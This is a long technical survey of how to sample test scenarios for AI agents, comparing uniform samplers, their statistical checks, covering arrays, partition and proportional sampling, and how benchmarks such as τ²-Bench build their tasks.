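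Testers who choose explicit weights need a different version of the test, because scenarios are then no longer meant to be equally likely. Pote and Meel (2023) point out in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* that the first such version, Barbarik2, could need a number of draws that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For some simple distributions, it needed more than 100 million draws at just over 30 variables. In their replacement, Barbarik3, the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Barbarik3 needed at least ten times fewer draws than Barbarik2 to test a weighted version of UniGen3, the 2020 successor to UniGen2, and at least 450 times fewer to test a weighted version of STS. The tester must be able to compute the intended probability of any given scenario, which is easy once the constraints have been compiled into a d-DNNF graph.

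### CMSGen

A test that takes minutes can guide the design of a sampler. In *Designing Samplers is Easy*, Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) built the sampler CMSGen by making the choices of an ordinary SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat, random. CMSGen repeatedly picks a variable at random, makes it true or false with equal probability, and works out what follows from the constraints. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause and backs up. After 100 contradictions it restarts, keeping the causes it has recorded.

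Golia and colleagues had no proof that CMSGen would sample close to uniformly. They tested it with Barbarik, changed settings such as the number of contradictions before a restart, and retested it until Barbarik accepted it on all 50 formulas in their test. Barbarik also accepted UniGen3 on all 50, but rejected QuickSampler on all 50 and STS on 36. On the formulas that both CMSGen and UniGen3 could sample, CMSGen was on average over 420 times faster.

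These results are weaker than they look, because Golia and colleagues used a much looser setting than the original experiments did. Barbarik needed only 1,836 draws to accept a sampler, but it only had to reject samplers at a distance of 1.8 or more from uniform. A sampler could leave out 89% of all valid scenarios and still be below that threshold. CMSGen had also been adjusted to pass this test. Like the shop's step-by-step generator, it builds each solution one random choice at a time, which tends to make both members of a pair about equally likely.

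CMSGen's four developers then designed a stricter test, ScalBarbarik, to expose the sampler's weaknesses (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022, *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers*). They suspected that its restarts skewed the sampling. If some solutions are easy to find and others can be reached only after many contradictions, a sampler that restarts after every 100 contradictions will mostly find the easy ones. ScalBarbarik works like Barbarik, but it builds the new formula from two parts that differ in how hard they are to solve. It does this with a cryptographic function, because such functions are designed to be hard to solve and the tester can adjust the difficulty.

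ScalBarbarik rejected CMSGen. When Soos and colleagues let CMSGen run longer between restarts, it became slower, and ScalBarbarik rejected it only on harder formulas. CMSGen is therefore fast partly because it restarts before reaching solutions that are hard to find. In an agent's domain, these might be scenarios in which many constraints interact, which a tester would not want to miss unknowingly.

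### Seven samplers and five tests

Zeyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested seven samplers with five statistical tests that look only at the draws, so none of them relies on a trusted sampler or on Barbarik's assumption. All but the first avoid counting every solution separately:

- The goodness-of-fit test is the chi-squared test described above, with one count for every solution.
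- The monobit test compares how many solutions have an even number of true variables with how many have an odd number.
- The variable-frequency test checks how often each variable is true.
- The selected-features test checks how many variables are true in each solution.
- The birthday test counts repeats, meaning pairs of identical draws.

Every test compares the draws with the values expected from a uniform sampler, which a model counter can compute. The birthday test, named after the puzzle about people in a room sharing a birthday, counts repeated solutions. With *N* draws from |*R*| solutions, a uniform sampler produces about *N*²/(2|*R*|) repeats. Zeyen and colleagues chose *N* for each formula to give about ten expected repeats.

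The formulas came from 128 models of configurable software, including the Linux kernel, and from a collection of industrial problems. Zeyen and colleagues kept only the 195 formulas from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 solutions within ten minutes and 400 MB of memory. For each sampler and test, they combined the p-values into one and set the significance threshold at 1%.

| Sampler | Tests passed | Mean repeats | Median repeats | Most repeats |
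|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | All five | 10.23 | 10 | 19 |
| KUS | Monobit, goodness of fit | 8.76 | 9 | 18 |
| SPUR | Monobit | 34.09 | 12 | 306 |
| Smarch | Birthday | 10.88 | 10 | 21 |
| STS | Goodness of fit | 16.09 | 6 | 1,055 |
| QuickSampler | None | 487.99 | 5 | 29,873 |
| CMSGen | None | 77,232.35 | 32 | 3,846,964 |

Only UniGen3 passed all five tests. CMSGen's average of 77,232 repeats is mostly due to a few formulas on which it repeatedly returned the same solutions. But even its median was 32, about as many repeats as a uniform sampler would produce if there were only a third as many solutions.

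The failures of SPUR and KUS are more surprising, because both algorithms provably draw with exactly equal probabilities. So does Smarch's method, which fixes one variable at a time according to exact counts. Zeyen and colleagues don't trace the cause in any of these programs, but they warn that an implementation mistake can break a guarantee. UniGen3's theorem is weaker, so a tester who relied only on the proofs would have had no reason to prefer it.

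Zeyen and colleagues combined the p-values using the harmonic mean, which makes the comparison strict because a single very small value can pull the result down. If a sampler's p-value is 0.00001 on one of 190 formulas, the combined value is below 0.002 however well the sampler does on the others. A failed test therefore shows that a sampler was clearly uneven on at least one formula, but it may have done well on most. The median of 12 repeats for SPUR suggests that its draws were often not far from uniform.

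STS passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 1.000, which means that its solution counts were more even than chance would produce. A uniform sampler returns some solutions more often than others by chance, so this result is not a sign of quality. STS still passed because the test only detects counts that are too uneven. Only 30 formulas were small enough to test for STS, and 44 for UniGen3.

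The choice of formulas favored UniGen3, which was already known to sample all 195 quickly, so the study didn't test it on formulas where it is slow or fails. Passing five tests also doesn't prove that a sampler is uniform, as Zeyen and colleagues acknowledge. But a theorem also supports UniGen3's uniformity, and the theorem and the test results reinforce each other.

SPUR's failure also affects Barbarik's results, because Chakraborty and Meel used SPUR as the trusted reference sampler, as did Golia and colleagues. A biased reference may fail to find the scenarios that the tested sampler neglects, so Barbarik may wrongly accept that sampler. Its rejections still hold, because a uniform sampler would return any two scenarios equally often, even if a biased reference supplied one of them. Zeyen and colleagues' conclusion that a test with a faulty reference is unreliable therefore applies only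 to acceptances.

#### Which tests suit an agent's domain

Zeyen and colleagues recommend starting with the variable-frequency test, which detected all six samplers that failed any test and took far less computation than the selected-features test. If time is short, they suggest dropping the goodness-of-fit test first.

A table like the shop's gives another reason to start with variable frequencies. Every scenario in the shop has seven true variables, plus an eighth if another customer has the same name. The monobit and selected-features tests would therefore check only one of the table's eight rows, the one about the other customer.

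The birthday test would not help much either. In 402 draws from the shop's domain, a uniform sampler produces about 10 repeats and the step-by-step generator about 11, which is too small a difference to notice. The variable-frequency test would easily show that the generator isn't uniform, because the generator draws refunds a quarter of the time instead of a third.

Small artificial problems are useful mainly for ruling out bad samplers quickly. Zeyen and colleagues also generated 900 random formulas with 30 variables each. KUS passed when tested on these, but it failed three of the five tests on the real formulas.

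### How many variables a sampler can handle

The largest formula in Meel's experiments with UniGen had 486,193 variables, but its independent support had only 31, so it has at most 2<sup>31</sup> solutions, or about 2.1 billion. A table with 20 variables of three values each has more combinations, about 3.5 billion.

| Variables in the formula | Independent support | Seconds per draw |
|---|---|---|
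| 486,193 | 31 | 783 |
| 63,797 | 25 | 34 |
| 19,594 | 41 | 86 |
| 12,125 | 52 | 79 |
| 1,628 | 72 | 2.4 |
| 1,101 | 72 | 1.8 |

Neither column predicts the time well by itself, because the structure of the constraints also affects it. Trying a sampler is usually quicker than working out in advance how long it will take.

The parity constraints that UniGen adds are slow to solve because a solver can deduce so little from them. It can deduce from the ordinary constraint "*a* or *b* or *c*" that *c* is true as soon as *a* and *b* are false. It can deduce nothing from a parity constraint on 16 variables until 15 of them have values, because the last one always determines whether the total is odd or even. Writing this constraint as ordinary "or" constraints takes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, of them, and each additional variable doubles the number. Solvers can use helper variables to split a long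 parity constraint into short ones, or treat several parity constraints as a system of equations, as CryptoMiniSat does. Both methods help, but long parity constraints remain hard to solve.

The Linux kernel's configuration model has 340,000 constraints and a little over 6,000 variables, about 1% as many variables as Meel's largest formula. Zeyen and colleagues call it the hardest of their configuration models. Most variables in such a model are options that a user can switch on or off, so there is less reason to expect a small set of variables to determine the rest. If all 6,000 were needed, an average parity constraint would have 3,000 variables instead of 16.

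Golia and colleagues ran UniGen3 on 110 configuration models, including several for operating systems. It drew 1,000 solutions within an hour for only six of them, and they continued the experiment with CMSGen, STS and QuickSampler. On problems like these, a tester may have to choose between a sampler that doesn't finish and one with no guarantee of uniformity. In another of their comparisons, however, on 70 formulas from other fields with a two-hour limit, UniGen3 succeeded on 18 formulas where CMSGen failed, and CMSGen succeeded on 19 where UniGen3 failed.

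### Numbers, arrays and real quantities

Agents' domains also contain amounts of money, dates and lists of records. A sampler for true/false variables can handle a whole number if the tester limits the number's range and a program translates it into bits. An amount of up to 65,535 cents takes 16 variables. A rule such as "the refund is at most the price paid" becomes a small circuit that compares the two amounts bit by bit, with helper variables for the intermediate results. Addition is also manageable, but multiplication needs much larger circuits.

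Here too, the number of bits is a poor predictor of difficulty. Meel tested SMTApproxMC, an approximate counter for such formulas, on several problems whose variables had 64 bits in total. It took 44 seconds to count the solutions of one problem with 1,183 operations, but between 4 and 11 hours for others with only 8 to 12 operations.

Arrays, which can represent a database, are harder because a constraint may refer to a record whose position isn't fixed, such as "the order that the customer mentions". The solver then has to consider every record the constraint could refer to. Real-valued quantities, such as a delay in seconds, have infinitely many possible values, so a sampler can't list the solutions or give each one the same positive probability.

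*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) presents pact, a counter for formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables. It counts only the combinations of discrete values. If the tester's variables are a tool fault and a continuous delay, pact counts each kind of fault once, provided at least one delay is compatible with it. Like UniGen, it adds random parity constraints, which divide the solutions into cells, until a cell has few enough solutions to list. It then multiplies the number of solutions in that cell by the number of cells, and takes the median of many estimates.

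Shaw and Meel gave pact an hour for each of 3,119 formulas from a public collection. It counted 456 of them, while the best earlier program counted 83. Results differed greatly between kinds of formula:

| Kind of formula | Formulas | Counted by pact | Counted by the earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length whole numbers and arrays | 2,713 | 284 | 11 |
| Fixed-length whole numbers and uninterpreted functions | 199 | 17 | 1 |
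| Fixed-length whole numbers and floating-point numbers | 129 | 117 | 71 |
| The same, with real numbers | 46 | 30 | 0 |
| Floating-point numbers and arrays | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Floating-point numbers, arrays and real numbers | 19 | 1 | 0 |

An uninterpreted function is one whose only fixed property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Most of the failures were on formulas with only whole numbers and arrays, and pact counted the solutions of about one in ten of these. This is a problem for testers who want to describe a whole database as one array. Shaw and Meel had already removed the formulas for which a solver couldn't find a solution within five seconds, so the failures come from counting solutions rather than finding one.

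On 64 formulas small enough to check, the counts that pact produced were off by 3% on average and by 26% at most, within the 80% that the theorem allows.

A sampler could probably reuse the parts of pact, which only counts solutions. UniGen needs an approximate count to decide how many parity constraints to add, and pact provides one and already lists the solutions in a cell. But Shaw and Meel didn't build such a sampler, and it would have to find and list a new cell for every independent draw. It would also be near-uniform only over the discrete values, because the solver would return whichever delay it found first. The tester would have to draw the delay separately, on a scale chosen for the purpose, or divide it into bands as the shop does with the time since purchase.

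### Which limit matters for agents

Drawing a scenario usually costs much less than running an agent on it. Suppose one run costs 50 cents for the language model, and a processor core costs five cents an hour. The largest formula in Meel's table takes 783 seconds per draw, which costs about one cent. The next slowest takes 86 seconds, which costs about a tenth of a cent. A test with 1,000 scenarios would then cost $500 for the agent and between $1 and $11 for the sampler. If the tester runs each scenario five times because agents don't always behave the same way, the agent's cost rises to $2,500 and the sampler's stays the same.

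The wait could still be a nuisance, since 1,000 draws at 86 seconds each take about a day on one core. But once UniGen has estimated the count, its draws can run in parallel, so 50 cores would finish in about half an hour. The tester can also draw the scenarios once and reuse them for every new version of the agent.

For a domain described by a table, even a large one, the number of runs therefore limits testing more than the sampler does. Forty variables with three values each have an independent support of at most 80 true/false variables, close to the 72 in the two fastest rows of Meel's table. If the constraints link only a few variables at a time, an exact sampler may sample from such a domain in a fraction of a second. But the tester can run perhaps a few thousand scenarios, a tiny fraction of the domain, and a faster sampler would not increase that number.

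The sampler becomes the bottleneck when the tester puts too much detail into the constraints. A starting database of 200 orders with 20 bits each has 4,000 true/false variables, approaching the size of the Linux model. A rule that spans orders, such as a limit on a customer's total refunds, would prevent a program from drawing the orders separately. It is usually better to let the sampler choose the few facts that could affect the agent, such as whether another customer has the same name, and have an ordinary program fill in the rest.

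### How to check a sampler

A tester can check a sampler in a day or so, and most of the steps take only a few minutes of work:

1. Check every drawn scenario against the constraints with a separate program. Some samplers, including QuickSampler, can return invalid ones.
2. Fix enough variables to leave a few thousand valid scenarios, draw at least 100 times as many, and run the chi-squared test. The shop can do this with its whole domain.
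3. Draw 10,000 scenarios from the full domain and compare the frequency of every value with its exact share, which a model counter can compute. In the shop, about 3,333 should be refunds, give or take 100. The step-by-step generator would produce about 2,500.
4. Do the same for pairs of values. A sampler could draw timeouts and customers with the same name equally often as it should but never together, and the agent's fault would then never appear. With so many comparisons, a few will look suspicious by chance, so divide the 1% threshold by the number of comparisons.
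5. Count repeats if the domain is small enough. About √(20|*R*|) draws should give ten. That is 402 draws for the shop and 4.7 million for a domain with 2<sup>40</sup> scenarios.
6. If the sampler has no proof, run Barbarik or ScalBarbarik as well. Discard the sampler if either rejects it, but don't treat acceptance as a guarantee.
7. Request scenarios in batches of the same size as in the real test, and record how many draws fail or run out of time. Save the random seed and the version of the program, and repeat the checks whenever the constraints or the program change.

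## What it means to cover a domain, and whether uniform draws find faults

Suppose the shop's tester has checked the sampler, drawn 300 scenarios uniformly and run the agent on all of them. These tests cover either 4% of the domain or nearly all of it, depending on what the tester counts.

The strictest measure of coverage is the share of valid scenarios that the agent has run. Allowing for a few repeats, the tests include about 295 of the 8,100 scenarios, or 3.6%. This measure is of little use for larger domains because it is always close to zero.

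A more useful measure is *t*-way coverage, the share of valid combinations of values of *t* variables that appear in at least one test. For *t* = 2, a timeout together with a vague request is one combination. Every test of the shop's agent contains 28 pairs of values, one for each pair of variables, so a few dozen tests can cover most of the 354 valid pairs. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) points out that testers can measure *t*-way coverage for any test set, however they built it.

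A combination with probability *p* per draw appears at least once in *n* draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, just as a single scenario does. Averaging this probability over all valid combinations gives the coverage the shop's tester can expect from 300 uniform draws.

| Variables combined (*t*) | Valid combinations | Expected share in 300 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 354 | Almost 100% |
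| 3 | 2,372 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 9,517 | 81% |
| 5 | 23,313 | 47% |
| 8 (complete scenarios) | 8,100 | 3.6% |

NIST lists the *t*-way coverage of test sets that engineers designed by conventional methods. The tests for one spacecraft component cover 96% of the valid pairs and 82% of the four-way combinations, while the tests for a train control system cover 83% and 32%. Of six test sets at Adobe, the best covers 65% of pairs, and the two worst cover 12% of pairs and 1% of triples.

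Testers who describe a domain as a formula can also measure how much of the formula their tests exercise. A program splits the formula into parts, such as "the request is a cancellation" and "the order is processing". It then checks whether each part is true in some test and false in another, wherever the constraints allow both. Two tests are enough for the shop's rule on cancellations, one that cancels an order in processing and one that exchanges a delivered order. But a test set can score 100% on this measure and still miss combinations that no constraint mentions, such as a timeout together with another customer with the same name.

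Testers want to know what share of the agent's faults their tests find. Calculating that share requires a complete list of the faults, so researchers can do it only for programs with known or planted faults. Everyone else has to use one of the other measures instead.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 295,624 test sets for open-source projects to check how closely such substitute measures tracked the tests' ability to find faults. Value combination coverage, which is based on the combinations that the tests contain, was a valid predictor. Measures of how evenly the tests are spread generally took less computation. The projects were conventional software, so the result may not carry over to agents.

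### Covering arrays

The fault in the shop's agent requires four values at once: a returned order, the oldest time band, a timeout and another customer with the same name. A uniform draw has a 1 in 300 chance of containing this combination, so the probability that 300 draws all miss it is (299/300)<sup>300</sup>, or 37%.

A covering array of strength *t* is a test set in which every valid combination of values of any *t* variables appears at least once. An array of strength 4 therefore always includes a test that combines the planted fault's four values, even if the tester doesn't know that they matter.

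Such an array needs at least 300 tests for the shop, because order status, time band, tool fault and payment method have 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations and each test contains only one.

Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can We Go?*, use a more general version of this argument. If no valid scenario contains more than one combination from a certain collection, the array needs a separate test for each of them. For the shop, this raises the minimum to 350:

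- A cancellation, an exchange, a shipped order and a returned order each determine both the request and the status. Each of these four values forms 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations with a time band, a tool fault and a payment method.
- A refund for a delivered order and an address change on an order in processing each take two variables to describe. Each forms 5 × 5 = 25 combinations with a time band and a tool fault.

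No scenario contains two of these 4 × 75 + 2 × 25 = 350 combinations, so covering them all takes at least 350 tests. By the same argument, strength 3 needs at least 110 tests and strength 5 at least 1,050, though the smallest possible arrays may be larger.

With 350 uniform draws, the tester would still have a 31% chance of missing the planted fault. A 95% chance of seeing every valid four-way combination would require about 4,400 uniform draws, so an array is far more efficient for that purpose.

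#### Building small arrays

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known construction for on/off switches. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, but six tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two switches. All the switches are on in the first test. Each switch is also on in two of the other five tests, and no two switches share the same two tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose two tests out of five, one for each switch.

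Any two switches are then both on in the first test. At most four of the other five tests have either switch on, so both are off in at least one. Because the two switches are on in different pairs of those five tests, each is also on at least once while the other is off. With 12 tests, the same construction handles 462 switches.

Constraints can break this construction. If two switches can't both be on, the first test is invalid. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem. Testers often build an array without the constraints and then repair it. Serra and colleagues developed the first exact integer programming method for the constrained problem (integer programming is a standard optimization technique). It handles only pairwise coverage of on/off variables. They also developed a faster method that often finds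 an array of the smallest possible size.

Krupke and colleagues' program, SampLNS, starts with an existing array, removes some of its tests and calculates the fewest tests that can replace them. It then repeats this with other tests. In runs on 47 configurable software systems, SampLNS found smaller arrays than earlier programs in 85% of cases, and in 63% it proved that no smaller array exists. One array it proved minimal was for a system with 1,179 options and 5,414 constraints.

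#### How many variables a fault involves

Arrays of low strength are useful because most known software faults depend on only a few conditions. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) write that interactions between relatively few parameters cause nearly all software failures. Qin and colleagues summarize the studies of fault reports behind this claim. Testing all pairs of values would have found over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study concluded that testing all six-way combinations would find nearly all faults.

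A strength-3 array for the shop might therefore find most faults with little more than 110 tests, but it could miss the planted one, which requires a combination of four values. Fault reports include only faults that somebody noticed, so faults that require many conditions at once are probably underrepresented. Agents may also differ from conventional software, because a language model's mistakes can depend on details of wording that no table lists.

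If a fault involves more variables than the array's strength, the array is hardly better than a random sample. Suppose the shop's agent paid the wrong customer only when the request was also vague. The share of scenarios that fail would drop from 1 in 300 to 1 in 900. A strength-4 array might contain the other four values together only once, with any one of the three levels of precision, so its chance of catching the fault could be as low as one in three. The chance for 350 uniform draws is 32%.

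High-strength arrays are also difficult to build for large domains. Forty variables with three values each have about 2.8 billion six-way combinations, and the program that builds the array must ensure that each one appears. A uniform sampler doesn't need to track combinations. Without constraints, about 2,200 uniform draws have a 95% chance of containing any particular six-way combination, and about 18,000 have at least a 95% chance of containing all 2.8 billion.

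Finally, an array is guaranteed to cover only combinations of the values in the tester's table. The shop's agent takes the first customer with a matching name, so the order of the records matters, but the table has no variable for it. If the program that fills the database ordered the records at random, a test with the right four values would reveal the fault only half the time. An array with one such test would then have a 50% chance of finding it, compared with 44% for 350 uniform draws. An agent that makes the mistake in only half of its runs would cause the same problem, so the tester may need to run each test several times.

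### Random testing and partition testing

Before covering arrays became common, software researchers argued about partition testing, a simpler alternative to random draws. The tester divides the domain into classes of similar inputs and tests at least one from each class. Intuitively, this should beat random draws, because they can miss whole classes.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos published a simulation that suggested otherwise. They divided the inputs of imaginary programs into 25 or 50 classes, and compared partition testing, which here meant one test from each class, with the same number of random tests from the whole domain. In each class, the program had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing.

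Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulation with varied settings. With 25 classes, partition testing found at least one failure 75% of the time and random testing 66% of the time. About 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be less work overall if the domain is hard to divide. In all these variations, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing. But Hamlet and Taylor noted that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, much more often than released software should.

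They then changed the model to find out when partition testing has a clear advantage. It had one when the tester sampled more heavily from regions where failures were likely. Whether all inputs in a class behaved alike mattered much less, although this had been the usual justification for dividing a domain into classes.

The shop shows how much the choice of classes matters. The table gives the chance that 300 tests trigger the planted fault.

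| How the tester chooses 300 tests | Chance of triggering the fault |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole domain | 63.3% |
| 75 for each of the four requests | 52.9% |
| 100 refunds, 100 address changes, 50 cancellations, 50 exchanges | 63.4% |
| 50 for each valid pair of request and status | 63.6% |
| One for each valid combination of request, status, time band, tool fault and shared name | 100% |

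Giving each request the same number of tests does worse than uniform draws because refunds, the only requests the fault affects, get fewer tests. If a fault affected 27 cancellations instead, the same 75 tests per request would find it 78% of the time. The last row shows the ideal case for partition testing, where the domain splits into 300 classes of 27 scenarios and one class contains all the failures and nothing else. But a tester who doesn't know about the fault has no particular reason to choose those five variables.

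#### Proportional sampling

In the table's third row, the number of tests for each request is proportional to its number of scenarios. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews a theorem that, with the same total number of tests, proportional sampling is never less likely than uniform draws from the whole domain to find at least one failure, wherever the failures are. It is also the only allocation with this guarantee, so every other one does worse than uniform draws for some programs.

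A short calculation shows why it is safe. Suppose class *i* contains a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the domain and the agent fails in a share *θ<sub>i</sub>* of that class. With *n* tests in total, the class gets *w<sub>i</sub>n* of them, and the probability that no test fails is

∏ (1 − *θ<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*w<sub>i</sub>n*</sup> ≤ (Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *θ<sub>i</sub>*))<sup>*n*</sup> = (1 − *θ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

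where *θ* is the failure rate over the whole domain. The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean. The right-hand side is the probability that *n* uniform draws all miss.

The theorem requires that the classes don't overlap and that the tester draws uniformly, independently and with replacement within each class. The tests must also divide exactly in proportion to the sizes of the classes. When they don't, Chen and colleagues suggest giving each class one test, then each further test to the class with the fewest tests for its size. Ten tests split across the shop's four requests would be three refunds, three address changes, two cancellations and two exchanges.

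Chen and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make proportional sampling the best strategy. The theorem assumes the tester knows nothing about where the failures are, and a tester who knows something may do better with another allocation. The gain over random testing is also usually small. In an experiment they cite, which used programs with planted errors and as many equal-sized classes as tests, the improvement averaged about 7.5% and was at most 27%.

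*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Part of the disagreement is about what testers know, because partition testing can be much better than uniform sampling when the tester guesses correctly where the failures are.

Proportional sampling also works for tests that compare several runs, which help when nobody can calculate the right answer for a single run. For example, the shop could check that changing a customer's tier from basic to gold doesn't change the refund amount. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) proved that proportional sampling is never worse than random selection for such tests either. Its experiments on eight programs with 184 planted faults agreed with the theory.

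Proportional sampling is easy to add to a uniform sampler for the shop. The tester fixes each valid pair of request and status in turn and draws the same number of scenarios for each. All 8,100 scenarios remain equally likely to appear, but the test set can't end up with too few refunds for returned orders by chance.

### PanSampler and the case against uniform draws

Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions* that uniformity is the wrong goal for a sampler. Tests take substantial resources to run, they argue, so a sampler should cover as much as possible with few of them. They cite experiments in which uniform sampling neither found faults consistently nor gave the best coverage. They also object to using uniformity to measure coverage, because checking it on large formulas takes far too many draws.

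Their own sampler, PanSampler, maximizes coverage of the formula's parts, counted bit by bit. It builds the test set one scenario at a time:

1. It generates 50 candidates with a solver that prefers values that have been rare so far. If a bit has mostly been 0 in the earlier tests, the solver usually tries 1 first.
2. It picks the candidate that covers the most new parts of the formula.
3. It looks for a better scenario nearby by requiring each variable in turn to take a different value, and adds the best one it finds to the test set.

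Lyu and colleagues tested PanSampler on nine configurable systems with known faults that appear only with certain combinations of options. One fault in the Linux kernel, for example, requires both a particular processor architecture and a particular power-management option. They compared PanSampler with SMTSampler and GuidedSampler, two earlier samplers that produce new solutions by modifying ones they have already found.

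| Share of known faults found | Tests with PanSampler | Tests with SMTSampler | Tests with GuidedSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.8 | 17.5 | 35.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 135.8 | 95.3 |
| 95% | 36.7 | 226.0 | 142.7 |
| 99% | 96.3 | 230.0 | 144.7 |

The averages cover only the systems on which all three samplers reached the target, four for the first two rows and three for the others. PanSampler needed 32.6% to 76.4% fewer tests than the better of its two competitors. It also found at least 70% of the faults in all nine systems, while the other two did so in only four. Even PanSampler reached 99% in only four systems.

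The savings don't show how PanSampler compares with uniform draws, because neither SMTSampler nor GuidedSampler samples uniformly. A third competitor, csb, is closer to the samplers in the previous section, since it translates the formula into true/false variables and passes it to a SAT sampler. It found 70% of the faults in only one system, so Lyu and colleagues left it out of the comparison of test numbers.

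In a separate experiment on coverage alone, csb did much better than SMTSampler and GuidedSampler. On the 130 large formulas where all four samplers covered 99.5% of the parts, PanSampler needed 7.4 solutions on average, csb 15.6, SMTSampler 90.1 and GuidedSampler 97.4.

Still, Lyu and colleagues have a good argument when the only goal is to find faults quickly. A sampler that takes earlier tests into account wastes fewer runs on situations it has already covered. But the resulting tests are not a random sample, so if 5 out of 100 PanSampler tests fail, the agent's failure rate over the domain could be much higher or lower than 5%. A covering array has the same limitation. A tester with enough money can use one test set to look for faults and a separate uniform sample to estimate the failure rate.

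### Estimating what the tests have not found

A random sample can also help estimate how many kinds of failure the tester has yet to see. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest. The more species appear only once in their sample, the more they have probably missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing, treating tests as individual animals and program behaviors as species.

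Suppose 20 of the shop's 300 tests fail, and the tester sorts the failures into nine kinds. Four kinds occurred once, two twice, and three four times each. To estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new kind, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. This gives 4/300, or 1.3%, so the tester can expect to run about 75 more tests to find a new kind.

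Another formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. If the tester has seen *S* kinds in *n* tests, with *f*<sub>1</sub> of them seen once and *f*<sub>2</sub> seen twice, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

For the shop this is 9 + (299/300) × 16/4, or about 13, so roughly four kinds of failure are still missing.

Böhme tried both methods on a fuzzer, a program that tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs. The fuzzer was looking for new execution paths in an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. The Chao1 estimate was that the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach. Twelve hours later, the two estimates were 0.8 in a million and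 97.9%, and Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably stop at that point.

The estimate of the total was not very accurate at first. The figures after 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 of them. The formulas assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, which a uniform sampler provides, but this fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found.

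The estimates apply only to what the sampler can generate, as Böhme notes, so they don't cover failures that need a variable missing from the tester's table. They also depend on how the tester sorts the failures. Someone who counts every wrong payment as one kind will get a lower estimate than someone who separates them by cause. If no test fails, both formulas give zero, even though the agent may still have faults.

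Estimating the failure rate and listing the failures also require very different numbers of tests. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had language models play users and judge the assistants they talked to. For each of two assistants, 32 such judges held one conversation on each of 15 tasks, then gave a score and listed the problems they noticed. Average scores from eight judges were 82% as reliable as those from 32, but the eight judges found only 42% as many different problems.

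The number of different problems grew roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>0.69</sup>, where *N* is the number of judges, so doubling the panel added about 60%. Each judge had its own personality and background, but 32 identical judges with neither gave nearly the same curves. The pattern therefore seems to come from holding more conversations rather than from differences between judges.

Jung and Na didn't verify that the reported problems were real. A program grouped similar remarks, and the exponent varied between 0.47 and 0.90 depending on how similar two remarks had to be to be grouped. In every case, though, new problems kept appearing after the scores had largely settled.

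The same thing can happen to the shop's tester. If the agent fails in about 5% of scenarios, 300 uniform draws estimate the failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Another 300 narrow the margin only to about 1.7 points, but they reduce the chance of missing the planted fault from 37% to 13%. The fault accounts for a third of a percentage point of the failure rate, so the tester could not tell from the overall score whether the agent still had it.

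## How agent benchmarks generate scenarios today

The shop's tester can state the probability of every scenario before drawing any. Agent benchmarks rarely allow this, even when a program generates their tasks. Some developers write down part of the domain, and some check every task with a solver or by running a known solution. But developers usually choose tasks for variety or difficulty, and they discard tasks in ways that change how often each kind appears. This makes it hard to interpret an agent's score as its pass rate over a domain.

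### Tasks assembled from parts

The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* come closest to a formally specified domain. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated them from small subtasks, each of which is one possible fault in a customer's phone service.

A subtask consists of three pieces of code. If the problem is airplane mode, the first piece switches airplane mode on before the conversation starts, the second contains the solution (switching it off), and the third checks at the end whether the phone has service. Mutually exclusive subtasks belong to the same group. The generator picks at most one subtask from each of 15 groups and joins their code into one task.

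Each group is a variable whose values are its subtasks and "none". Every subtask has its own check, so the generator also produces an oracle for any combination of subtasks. A program then carries out the solution and confirms that the checks all pass when it is complete, and not before.

This method gave 2,285 tasks, few enough to list, so drawing a uniform sample would take one line of code. Barres and colleagues instead chose 114 tasks that balance three kinds of complaint and different numbers of subtasks. The resulting mix can differ a lot from that of a uniform draw. Suppose there were ten groups with one subtask each. There are 45 ways to choose two subtasks but 252 ways to choose five, so only 37% of the combinations with at least two subtasks would have two, three or four, compared with 63% of the benchmark's 114 tasks.

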